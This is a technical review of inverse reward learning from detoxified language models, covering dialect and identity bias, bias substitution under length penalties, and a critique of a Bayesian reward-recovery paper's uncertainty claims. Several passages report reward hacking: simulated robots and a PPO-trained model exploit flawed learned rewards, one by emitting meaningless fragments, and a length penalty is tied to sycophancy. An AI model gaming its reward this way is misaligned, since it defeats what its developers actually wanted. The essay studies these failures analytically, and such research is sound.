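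Fitting procedures return a single answer, so they need a rule for choosing among weights that fit equally well. A common rule is to penalise the sum of the squared weights. Among pairs of weights that add up to −2, this selects (−1, −1), which gives both features equal weight regardless of their true weights.

The division is less even when one feature is more prominent in the input. The detoxification studies fit a linear layer to a frozen language model's internal representation of each text. If informal spelling shifts that representation three times as far as an insult does, the smallest weights that fit the pairs put 90% of the penalty on spelling, because a larger shift needs less weight to change the reward by the same amount. The penalty may therefore fall mostly on whatever the frozen model represents most strongly.

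### Why detoxified models supply such pairs

Even an expert that learned exactly the right reward produces somewhat misleading evidence. In the example, two-thirds of the untrained model's insults are informal, compared with 43% of its friendly texts. Training on (−2, 0) removes nearly all the insults, and this alone lowers the share of informal texts from 50% to 43%. Informal spelling will therefore be more common in the rejected texts of the pairs. A fit can correct for this with enough data, because friendly informal texts occur too, but it may not if there is little data or the correlation is stronger.

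Detoxification also changes a model's writing in unintended ways. In Joselowitz and colleagues' adjective demonstration, for example, it narrowed the model's non-toxic vocabulary. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to compare GPT-2's continuations with those from the same model after each of four detoxification methods. Every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the crowdworkers found the continuations from one method, GeDi, less on topic than the original model's, and crowdworkers rated the continuations from three of the four methods less fluent.

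A reward fitted to such outputs could learn to favour changing the subject. Bou and colleagues use a fixed length, so length can't affect the comparison, but topic, fluency and register still can. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test any methods that use reinforcement learning, and an expert trained with a strong KL penalty may change less.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage spurious features can do. They used simulated robots, for which they could write down the true reward. In the three main tasks, a robot had to move the tip of its arm to a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch a person's itch.

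For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and then replaced some fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave 324 runs ranging from excellent to very poor. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of runs according to the true reward, fitted a small neural network to the labels, and trained a new policy on the network's scores.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
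|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing policies higher than the successful ones, so reinforcement learning had worked and the rewards were at fault.

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the runs, so the distance to the mouth and the *signed* distance, which turns negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, were almost interchangeable in the data. The learned reward relied on the signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, good runs happened to involve slightly faster joints, and the new policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds not found in the data. The learned weight on speed was small, but the policy could increase the speed so much that the small weight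 hardly mattered.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for failures in which a learned reward depends on a spurious correlation.

More data helped in some tasks but not in others. Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at scratching only from 0% to 1%. Accuracy predicted behaviour poorly throughout. When the labels contained errors, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards trained on less data with 98.5%.

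Tien and colleagues also tried removing inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in step with the number removed. It did not improve in the feeding task, because the learned reward misused a relevant input, the distance between spoon and mouth. A toxicity reward based only on insulting words could fail in the same way, for example by penalising someone who quotes an insult to object to it.

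Two common remedies also failed. Tien and colleagues used a classifier trained in advance to estimate how far the policy strayed from the data, and subtracted a penalty for this from the reward, but the policy exploited the classifier's errors too. The KL penalty for language models is less vulnerable to this because developers can calculate it from the probabilities of the original and retrained models. Tien and colleagues also gathered new preferences on the current policy's behaviour, ten runs at a time for 50 rounds, but success remained poor. This gives reason to doubt that new evidence from the retrained policy will correct a reward, though they describe the test as preliminary.

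One partial exception was a task where a simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward no longer clearly preferred the worse policy. Toxicity is not much like forward speed, since it depends on many words and on who is talking to whom. But the robots' reward models started from random weights, while a language model already represents toxicity well before any reward fitting. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how often such failures happen with text.

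### Identity terms and dialect

Two well-documented spurious features for toxicity are mentions of minority groups and the use of African American English. Dixon and colleagues (2018) and Sap and colleagues (2019) found the problem in toxicity datasets and the classifiers trained on them, and Xu and colleagues give two explanations. First, many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur unusually often in toxic text. Second, annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for offensive language.

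These causes need different fixes. If toxic comments often mention minorities, the labels may be correct, and adding harmless comments that mention the same groups weakens the correlation. But if annotators misjudge a dialect, the labels are wrong, and collecting more from the same annotators repeats the error.

Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that detoxified language models inherit both problems. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text's tokens. One detoxification method, PPLM, multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities.

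If we treat the detoxified model as the expert, the inversion formula gives a typical 20-token tweet of the first kind a reward of about −15β (−20β ln 2.1) from these figures, and one that mentions a minority about −29β. A perfectly accurate recovery would thus lower a harmless tweet's reward by a further 14β for mentioning a minority.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With the detoxification method GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. GPT-2 and these methods are now outdated, so the sizes of the effects are only of historical interest, but their cause, biased toxicity labels, does not depend on the model.

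Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open reward models for dialect bias. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated them into African American English using rules for grammar and spelling. Every model was less accurate on the translated texts, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, where a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in the original wording but scored an answer containing a PIN higher after translation.

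All 17 reward models also scored the original answers higher than their translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Some of the penalty may be for clumsy text, since rule-based translations can read oddly. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness.

Mire and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, most of them tweets. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts came without prompts and don't look much like a chatbot's answers. The loss of accuracy is reasonably well supported, but the evidence that reward models generally score the dialect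 lower is mixed.

What a reward model should prefer is also debatable. Given a prompt in African American English, all 17 reward models favoured an answer in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as *less* trustworthy than one that didn't, so users don't always want an answer in their own dialect. That doesn't excuse the models' worse judgements about which answer is helpful or safe.

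#### When the ground truth is biased

If the ground-truth reward is a toxicity classifier that penalises African American English, an expert trained on it learns to avoid the dialect, and a reward model recovered accurately from that expert reproduces the penalty. A high correlation between the recovered reward and the ground truth then partly measures how well the bias was copied. Checking against human labels doesn't help if the annotators made the same mistake as the people who labelled the classifier's training data.

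Fitting the reward can also add a bias that the ground truth lacks, as it could in the two-feature example. Comparing the recovered reward with the ground truth can expose this bias, but only on texts that contain either the dialect or the toxicity but not both. Joselowitz and colleagues took a step toward such a test by paraphrasing texts and removing insults.

### Breaking the correlation

The direct fix is a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ in only one feature, such as a formal insult and an equally formal polite sentence. If the right weights are (−2, 0), annotators will prefer the polite sentence 88% of the time, while (0, −2) predicts an even split. If both sets of weights start out equally probable, about 14 such pairs will, on average, make the right weights a hundred times more probable than (0, −2). Ruling out (−1, −1) to the same standard takes about 70 pairs because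 those weights predict 73%, which is closer to 88%.

Edited texts are harder to label in reward recovery than in ordinary preference learning. An annotator can judge an edited text, but a label in a recovered pair records only which model wrote which text, and neither model wrote the edited one. Someone with both models' weights can calculate how much training changed the edited text's probability. Someone without the weights can choose the prompts instead. If a prompt is friendly and full of informal spelling, both models will probably continue in that style, so their outputs will differ more in insults than in spelling.

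Both approaches only reveal what the expert learned, including any penalty on African American English, so someone still has to decide whether that penalty is unwanted.

#### What causal methods assume

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain when preference data can support causal conclusions, such as how annotators would react if only the tone of an answer changed. The recorded choice must be the one the annotator would make when shown those exact texts. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which texts people see and which they prefer. This condition fails if, for example, doctors ask technical questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do.

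Every combination of prompt and answers must also have some chance of occurring. Natural language can't realistically meet this condition, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker ones. A limited set of underlying features must determine the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of occurring. The data then identify differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, including answers that are not in the data.

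The two-feature example violates the last condition, because no text has an insult without informal spelling. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that no method can separate perfectly correlated features, and that strong correlations greatly increase the amount of data needed. Their framework explains why the two features can't be separated in this example and which combinations of features the data would need to include, but it doesn't supply those combinations.

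Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under either of two sets of assumptions, a method can isolate the non-spurious features of a text and fit the reward to those alone.

One version requires a measurement of the unwanted attribute, such as length. The theorem assumes that each text is an invertible function of hidden variables, so no information about them is lost, and that the hidden variables tied to the unwanted attribute vary enough as that attribute changes. The method keeps every hidden variable that is statistically independent of the attribute and discards the rest.

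This independence requirement is a serious problem for toxicity. In the two-feature example, insults always accompany informal spelling. If a developer names informal spelling as the unwanted attribute, insults also count as spurious under the definition, and the method discards the feature the reward should measure. With a weaker correlation, the theorem's guarantee still covers only features that are independent of the dialect, and toxicity labels in the usual datasets are not independent of it. A developer would first have to collect or reweight data so that toxicity and dialect are no longer correlated, and that step would itself remove most of the problem.

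The other version does not need the measurement, but it needs several annotators whose rewards are linear in the hidden features and sufficiently varied. Every annotator must care about all the relevant features, and no spurious feature may influence every annotator. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious feature shared by everyone would look the same as a genuine one. If none of the annotators knows African American English, their shared misreading of it passes as a genuine preference. Reward recovery usually has only one "annotator", the expert, and adding experts trained on the same toxicity classifier would not provide the required variety.

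#### Editing a finished reward model

When researchers can produce good counterfactual pairs, they can sometimes remove a bias without retraining. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for formatting bias in *SteerRM*. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold type, and then strip out the markup without changing the words.

Sun and colleagues ran both versions through a reward model and examined its internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a text. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where wrong answers often have the more attractive formatting, accuracy rose by an average of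 7.3 points across six reward models.

Markdown is an unusually convenient target because a program can check that the markup is gone, removing it leaves the words unchanged, and most of the relevant features are in the network's first few layers. Translating a sentence into another dialect changes its words and, as the naturalness ratings suggest, may change more than the dialect. Suppressing features found through such translations could also make the model worse at interpreting the text. Still, an approach like this could suit a recovered reward built on a model that already has a trained sparse autoencoder.

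All these methods need somebody to decide which features are spurious. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, try to make that decision more systematic. Studying human judgements in fields from fiction to software, they check whether a candidate criterion carries information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it merely correlates with another criterion, as first-person writing does with a popular genre. They also ask a language model whether the criterion is worth valuing. Statistics can inform the first two checks, but the third covers questions such as whether informal spelling makes a message worse, which people disagree about.

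### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose the rejected texts all contain insults, informal spelling and a mention of a minority group. The smallest weights that add up to −2 are now about −0.67 for each of the three features. A developer notices the penalty on spelling, deletes that feature and fits the reward again. The remaining weights become −1 each, so removing the spelling feature has increased the penalty for mentioning a minority group by half.

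In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that something similar can happen during policy training even when the developer leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the scores of an open reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

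| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only this accuracy and the length of responses would have concluded that the repair had worked. Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressing doubt takes words, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. This is plausible, but the experiment varied only the penalty, so it can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the reward model favouring confidence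 and how much from having less room to answer.

A penalty on length might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

They also tested two published length corrections on five reward models with best-of-n selection, which compares answers to the same prompt. One correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, using the same set of prompts, the correction overshot and four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers. Three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.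 On a set of maths problems, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

A theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows why better test sets can't solve this. They hold the reward, the repair and the test texts fixed and vary only the reference policy. With one policy the repair succeeds, with a second it succeeds but worsens another bias, with a third it merely swaps one bias for another, and with a fourth it removes something useful. Any score on the fixed test texts is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward, because the texts don't depend on which model the developer will train. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had been swapped for another.

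Comparing policies trained with and without the repair does separate the four cases, provided the comparison covers both true quality and the other features that might have shifted. This applies to the step in which Beigi and colleagues repair a recovered reward. For a toxicity reward, the comparison would have to include dialect, mentions of minorities, topic and fluency in the retrained model's output. Even then, it can rule out substitution only among the features that were measured.

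## Recovering a distribution of rewards instead of one

Bayesian IRL recovers a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in 2007 for problems small enough to write out as a table. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers can use the posterior to train a policy that does well under many plausible rewards, or to collect more evidence where it would reduce the uncertainty most. Computing the posterior exactly is intractable, as *X-KD* (2026) explains, so researchers fit a simpler distribution to it.

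In the Alignment Auditor (ICLR 2026), Bou and colleagues fit a posterior over rewards to the outputs of a detoxified language model, test where the posterior is reliable, and then train the original model on the posterior's average reward.

### Fitting the posterior

Bou and colleagues run each expert or baseline continuation $o$ through the frozen language model, average its internal states over the tokens, and standardise the resulting features $\phi(o)$. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$.

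The prior treats each weight in $\theta$ as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v_0$. No feature starts out more important than another, and very large weights are unlikely. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the observed pairs for any choice of weights:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta) = \prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i\big), \qquad \Delta\phi_i = \phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-)$$

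Here $o_i^+$ is the expert's text, $o_i^-$ is the baseline's, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to this probability times the prior.

No simple formula describes that product, so Bou and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In their family, the mean-field Gaussians, each weight has its own mean $\mu_j$ and variance $v_j$, and the weights are uncorrelated. They choose the distribution $q$ that maximises

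$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first term favours weights that predict the pairs, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior $p(\theta)$. A fit takes 3,000 steps of 256 pairs each.

In the main experiments, Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds. The posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next, and each round runs for another 3,000 steps. After each round, they calculate the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures how narrow the posterior is. For uncorrelated weights, this is $\sum_j \log v_j$. They treat a steady fall in this number as evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking.

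### Results by task and model size

The toxicity experiments cover six models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. Rewards recovered with larger models generally ranked texts better. Some small models gave rewards that Bou and colleagues call "calibrated but uninformative" because their predicted probabilities were about right but barely distinguished one text from another.

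They also tried a helpfulness task, with an open helpfulness reward model as the ground truth. The table gives the results for the two Llama models. AUROC is the probability that the reward correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each class, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
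| AUROC, single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1, single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |
| Typical variance per weight | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The larger model was clearly better at judging single texts for toxicity, but size made almost no difference for helpfulness. The reported helpfulness results cover only how well the reward fits and do not include any retraining.

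Log-determinants can't be compared across models of different widths, because the log-determinant is a sum over features. Bou and colleagues present the 8B model's lower log-determinant as a sign that its reward is more identifiable, but that model has 4,096 features and the smaller one has 2,048. Dividing by the number of features and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the variances, shown in the last row. By that measure, the larger model's posterior is wider on both tasks.

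A pairwise accuracy of 75% may also reflect more than toxicity. On high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the baselines' continuations were toxic. If 26% of the baseline texts in the pairs were toxic and none of the expert's were, a reward that recognised only clear toxicity would get those pairs right and half of the rest by guessing, for an accuracy of 63%. The other 12 points would have to come from finer differences in the toxicity score or from unrelated changes in the expert's writing, and the accuracy figure can't separate the two.

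#### A puzzle about calibration

A Brier score is the average squared error of predicted probabilities. If a reward puts a pair in the wrong order, it gives the correct order a probability below 50%, so the squared error for that pair is above 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs in the wrong order, the Brier score must be at least 0.062. Bou and colleagues report 0.053, and their other pairwise Brier scores for the Llama models are also below their minimums.

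The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, before measuring calibration. The expert's text always comes first in these pairs, so if the curve includes an offset, the offset can raise every probability, including those of misordered pairs. That would explain the low calibration errors for pairs, but the errors would then partly reflect the order in which the researchers listed the texts. The single-text figures don't have this problem, and their calibration error fell from 0.094 for the 1B model to 0.052 for the 8B model, which gives some support to the claim that larger models are better calibrated.

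### Five rounds or one

For Llama-3.2-1B, Bou and colleagues compared the five-round procedure with a single round.

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.7597 | 0.7524 |
| AUROC, single texts | 0.7954 | 0.8323 |
| F1, single texts | 0.7356 | 0.7508 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, single texts | 0.1272 | 0.0683 |

They conclude that sequential updates effectively eliminate non-identifiability, even though accuracy hardly differs. This would be surprising, because in exact Bayesian inference it makes no difference how the data are divided:

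$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_1,\mathcal{D}_2) \propto p(\mathcal{D}_2\mid\theta)\,p(\mathcal{D}_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Processing the data in two steps gives the same exact posterior as processing it all at once, because the same factors are multiplied together. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (Broderick, Boyd and Wibisono, 2013) uses this property to update a posterior as new documents arrive. The results can differ when each posterior is approximate. Streaming methods approximate again after every update, and information lost in one approximation is missing from the next prior (*A trust-region method for stochastic variational inference with applications to streaming data*, 2015).

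So it matters whether the single-round run used all the pairs or only a fifth of them, which the paper doesn't state. The published log-determinants offer a clue. With 2,048 features, −196 corresponds to a typical variance of 0.91 per weight, and −897 to 0.65. If the prior variance was 1, precision (one divided by the variance) rose by about 0.10 in the single round and 0.55 over five rounds. The second increase is 5.5 times the first, close to what five times as many pairs would produce.

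Accuracy points the other way. Bou and colleagues report that pairwise accuracy rose from round to round, so the first of the five rounds should have been less accurate than the last. Yet the single-round run was slightly *more* accurate than the finished five-round run. It may therefore have used all the pairs. It would still have had only 3,000 steps instead of 15,000, and if the variances had not settled by then, the longer run would have ended up narrower for that reason alone. (A difference of 0.7 points in accuracy could also be chance.)

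There is a further possibility if both runs saw the same data. Setting the derivative of the fitting objective with respect to $v_j$ to zero gives the variance that a fully converged fit would reach:

$$\frac{1}{v_j} = \frac{1}{v_j^{\text{prior}}} + \alpha^2\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\big[P_i(1-P_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2$$

$P_i$ is the predicted probability that the expert wrote the text it did write. Every pair adds precision, and the five rounds together use the same pairs as the single batch. If $P_i(1-P_i)$ were constant, as its counterpart is in ordinary linear regression, one batch and five rounds would give identical variances. But a pair predicted with 95% confidence adds only about a fifth as much precision as a pair at 50%, and each round calculates $P_i$ from its own posterior. The variances could therefore differ, but only because of the approximation, since the exact posterior would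 be the same.

Whichever explanation is right, the comparison doesn't show that splitting the data reduces ambiguity. One fit on all the pairs, run until the variances stop changing, would show whether it does.

### Why contraction is weak evidence

The sum in the formula for $v_j$ can't be negative, so the posterior of a converged fit is never wider than its prior, whatever the pairs contain. In Bou and colleagues' setup, the posterior could therefore expand only if optimisation were incomplete or noisy, although they propose treating expansion as a warning of conflicting evidence or a badly chosen model.

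The posterior would contract even if a coin toss decided each label. Random labels keep the predictions near 50%, where $P_i(1-P_i)$ is largest, so they might make it contract faster. A monotonic decline in the log-determinant is therefore a poor test of whether the pairs contain any information about the reward.

#### When features go together

The diagonal approximation makes this worse. In the earlier example of insults that always come with informal spelling, the pairs determine only the sum of the two weights. Take a prior variance of 1 and enough pairs to add 50 to each entry of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix:

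$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 51 & 50 \\ 50 & 51 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & -0.495 \\ -0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the exact posterior, which has covariance $\Sigma$, each weight is very uncertain, with a variance of 0.505. The two weights are almost perfectly negatively correlated, so a larger penalty on insults implies a smaller penalty on spelling. A diagonal approximation can't represent that correlation. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the best diagonal approximation to a Gaussian has variances equal to one divided by the diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Here that is 1/51, or about 0.02, which understates each weight's variance by a factor of about 26.

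To see what this does to the rewards, we need the variance of a weighted sum. Since $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$,

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\theta-\mu)^\top\phi(o)\big)^2\Big] = \phi(o)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(o)$$

| Text | Reward variance, exact posterior | Reward variance, diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Informal insult | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Formal insult | 0.505 | 0.020 |
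| Friendly informal message | 0.505 | 0.020 |

With the exact posterior, an auditor would learn that the reward of an informal insult is well determined and that the other two are not. The approximation reverses the order of uncertainty, so an auditor who relied on it would worry most about informal insults, the one kind of text for which the candidate rewards agree.

Ten times as many pairs of the same kind would lower the diagonal log-determinant from −7.9 to −12.4. But the exact variance for a formal insult would only fall from 0.505 to 0.5005, so it would remain just as unclear whether the penalty applies to insults or to spelling. The exact log-determinant would also fall, from −4.6 to −6.9, because the sum of the weights would become more certain. A log-determinant combines the uncertainty in all directions, so a large reduction in one direction can hide the lack of any reduction in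 another. A better measure of non-identifiability would be the largest variance that remains in any direction, or the variance for the texts the developer cares about.

Both papers on this approximation suggest that the two-feature case is typical. Margossian and Saul show that when all the weights are equally and positively correlated, the approximate variances shrink relative to the true ones as the number of features grows, towards a tenth of their size if the correlation is 0.9. The gaps in entropy and log-determinant per feature both go to zero. An auditor could therefore have a nearly correct log-determinant per feature and still greatly underestimate the variance of every weight.

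Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study the uncertainty of predictions instead of weights in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. For linear regression with equal prior variances, they prove that the diagonal approximation overstates this uncertainty on average for the training inputs, but understates it on average for inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. The theorems don't transfer exactly to Bou and colleagues' model, which is logistic. But Odgers and colleagues saw related behaviour in small neural networks, and the internal states of a language model are usually strongly correlated.

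### Tests for unfamiliar texts

An auditor also needs to know what kind of uncertainty a text has. Bou and colleagues split the entropy of a prediction into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big[p(y\mid o,\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal{H}[p(y\mid o,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(\theta;y\mid o,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

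The label $y$ is the predicted preference. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise that would remain if we knew the right weights. If every plausible reward gives a text a 50% chance of being acceptable, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If half the plausible rewards give it 10% and the other half 90%, the average and the total entropy are the same, but 0.37 nats are epistemic, because learning which reward is right would reduce the entropy by that amount.

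Over the five rounds, the median entropy fell from about 0.2 to almost zero for pairs, but only from 0.64 to 0.57 for single texts. Since the epistemic part was small, Bou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining entropy to texts that are inherently ambiguous. That conclusion depends on the diagonal posterior. If it is too narrow for texts with one feature but not the other, the epistemic part leaves out disagreement between rewards.

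#### Why variance follows distance

Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between a text's reward variance and its Mahalanobis distance from the training texts. They take this as confirmation that the model "is aware of its own uncertainty". Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a set of features is, given how the features vary and correlate in the training texts. If $m$ is their average and $C$ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

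$$D^2(o) = (\phi(o)-m)^\top\,C^{-1}\,(\phi(o)-m)$$

This closely resembles the formula for reward variance, which accounts for much of the correlation. Standardising the features makes $m$ zero and gives every feature the same spread. The weights should then have similar posterior variances, so the reward variance is roughly a constant times $\|\phi(o)\|^2$, the squared length of the feature vector. If Bou and colleagues calculated the distance from each feature's own variance, ignoring correlations between features, $D^2$ is also $\|\phi(o)\|^2$. The correlation between variance and squared distance would then be close to 1 for any set of labels, including random ones.

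With the full covariance matrix, less of the result follows automatically. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the squared length and the squared distance correlate at only 0.74. A value of 0.989 would then be evidence about how the features of these texts are distributed, but not about the reward, because neither quantity depends directly on which text the expert wrote. The paper doesn't specify which covariance matrix it used.

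Using exact inference instead of the approximation wouldn't make the test more informative. Given many pairs of unrelated texts from similar distributions, the exact posterior covariance is approximately proportional to $C^{-1}$, so variance would still follow squared distance. This is partly as it should be, since a reward fitted to certain texts is less certain far from them. But a high correlation would then show that the formula works, not that the uncertainty is right. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of the 0.989 correlation depends on the expert's behaviour.

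Odgers and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the training inputs lie along one line that isn't parallel to any single feature's axis. As the number of features grows, the diagonal approximation returns to the prior, so the variance of a prediction approaches the prior variance times the squared length of the input, the same as it would be without any data. Language-model features don't lie along one line, but most of their variation may be confined to relatively few directions, which would produce a milder version of the same effect.

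#### The injected markers

In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. They then used AUC (also called AUROC) to compare how well three signals distinguished the affected outputs from the rest.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity probability from an output classifier | about 0.55–0.58 |
| Posterior mean reward | about 0.63–0.70 |
| Reward variance | about 0.86–0.88 |

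The results held whether 20%, 30% or 50% of the outputs were marked. Reward variance is useful for flagging unusual inputs, and an auditor who already has the posterior can get it with no extra work.

The comparison with the toxicity classifier is less impressive than it looks, because a good one should ignore an irrelevant keyword. A more natural baseline is the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no reward or posterior. Given the correlation of 0.989, it would probably detect the markers about as well.

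The test also doesn't show whether the reward relies on a shortcut. Bou and colleagues argue that a robust reward should become less certain on texts with a spurious feature, while a reward that has learned a shortcut stays confident. But by their account, they use the markers to probe a reward that is already fitted, and a reward can't have learned to rely on a keyword that was absent from its training pairs. The spurious features that cause trouble are the ones present in the training pairs, such as informal spelling in toxic texts, and texts with familiar features tend to have low variance.

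A harder test would add a keyword to most of the baseline's texts before fitting, then test the reward on harmless texts that contain it. If toxicity and the keyword nearly always occurred together, the exact posterior should be uncertain about those harmless texts. Based on the two-feature example, we expect the diagonal approximation to be far too confident.

### Training on the average reward

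In the last stage, which is the most relevant to steering, Bou and colleagues used the posterior mean from each round, $\hat R(o) = \mu^\top\phi(o)$, as the reward for training the original Llama-3.2-1B with PPO. They compared these runs with training on the ground-truth toxicity classifier.

The first-round reward led to reward hacking. Training was unstable and the final toxicity was worse than with later rewards. In the published examples, the model answered one prompt with "Edit. And" and another with "Mcument?)", fragments that contain no insults but are useless as text.

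From the second round onwards, the average reward and the KL divergence closely followed those of the ground-truth run, and toxicity on held-out prompts fell by a comparable amount over five runs. The example continuations became fluent and mostly stayed on topic. This change supports checking what a policy writes after training before trusting the reward that trained it.

Bou and colleagues credit the improvement to the narrower posterior, but PPO received only the posterior's mean, so the narrowing can't have helped directly. The second-round fit also had twice as many pairs and steps as the first, and either increase would improve the mean. An ordinary single-reward fit with the same pairs and steps might have improved just as much, so without that comparison we can't tell what the Bayesian method contributed.

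The scale of the reward may also have changed between rounds, and with it the strength of optimisation. Normalising each round's rewards before training would have ruled this out.

Averaging internal states over tokens may also explain the fragments. An average over three tokens is about 2.6 times as extreme as an average over 20 if the tokens' states vary independently. In a linear reward, more extreme features allow more extreme scores, and the training pairs of roughly 20-token texts would have contained few fragments to correct them. By the same reasoning, the fragments' reward variance would have been nearly seven times that of ordinary texts. A training method that penalised reward variance might therefore have avoided the fragments, even with the first-round posterior.

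If the single-round run in the earlier comparison resembled round one, the result is also a reason to be cautious about pairwise accuracy. That run ordered 76.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.2% for the finished sequential run, so the kind of reward that produced fragments would have scored slightly higher.

There is little evidence for the quality of the later policies. The published examples show two prompts at two checkpoints for each round, and the quantitative measures cover reward, KL divergence and toxicity, but not relevance or fluency. One fourth-round continuation still contains a swear word, and one from the fifth round contains a made-up rule banning men from company boards, though a model of this size would probably make such mistakes anyway.

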